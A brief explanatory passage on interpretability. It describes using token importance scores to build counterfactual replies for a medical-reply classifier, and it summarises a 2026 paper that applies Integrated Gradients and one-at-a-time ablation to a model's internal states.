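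Importance scores are still useful for deciding what to edit. If "tablets" has the highest score in most of the replies that the medical classifier flags, the researcher has good reason to write replies that mention tablets without recommending them. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies the same two steps to a model's internal states. It uses Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each of many small changes to those states matters, then removes the changes one at a time and measures the effect.
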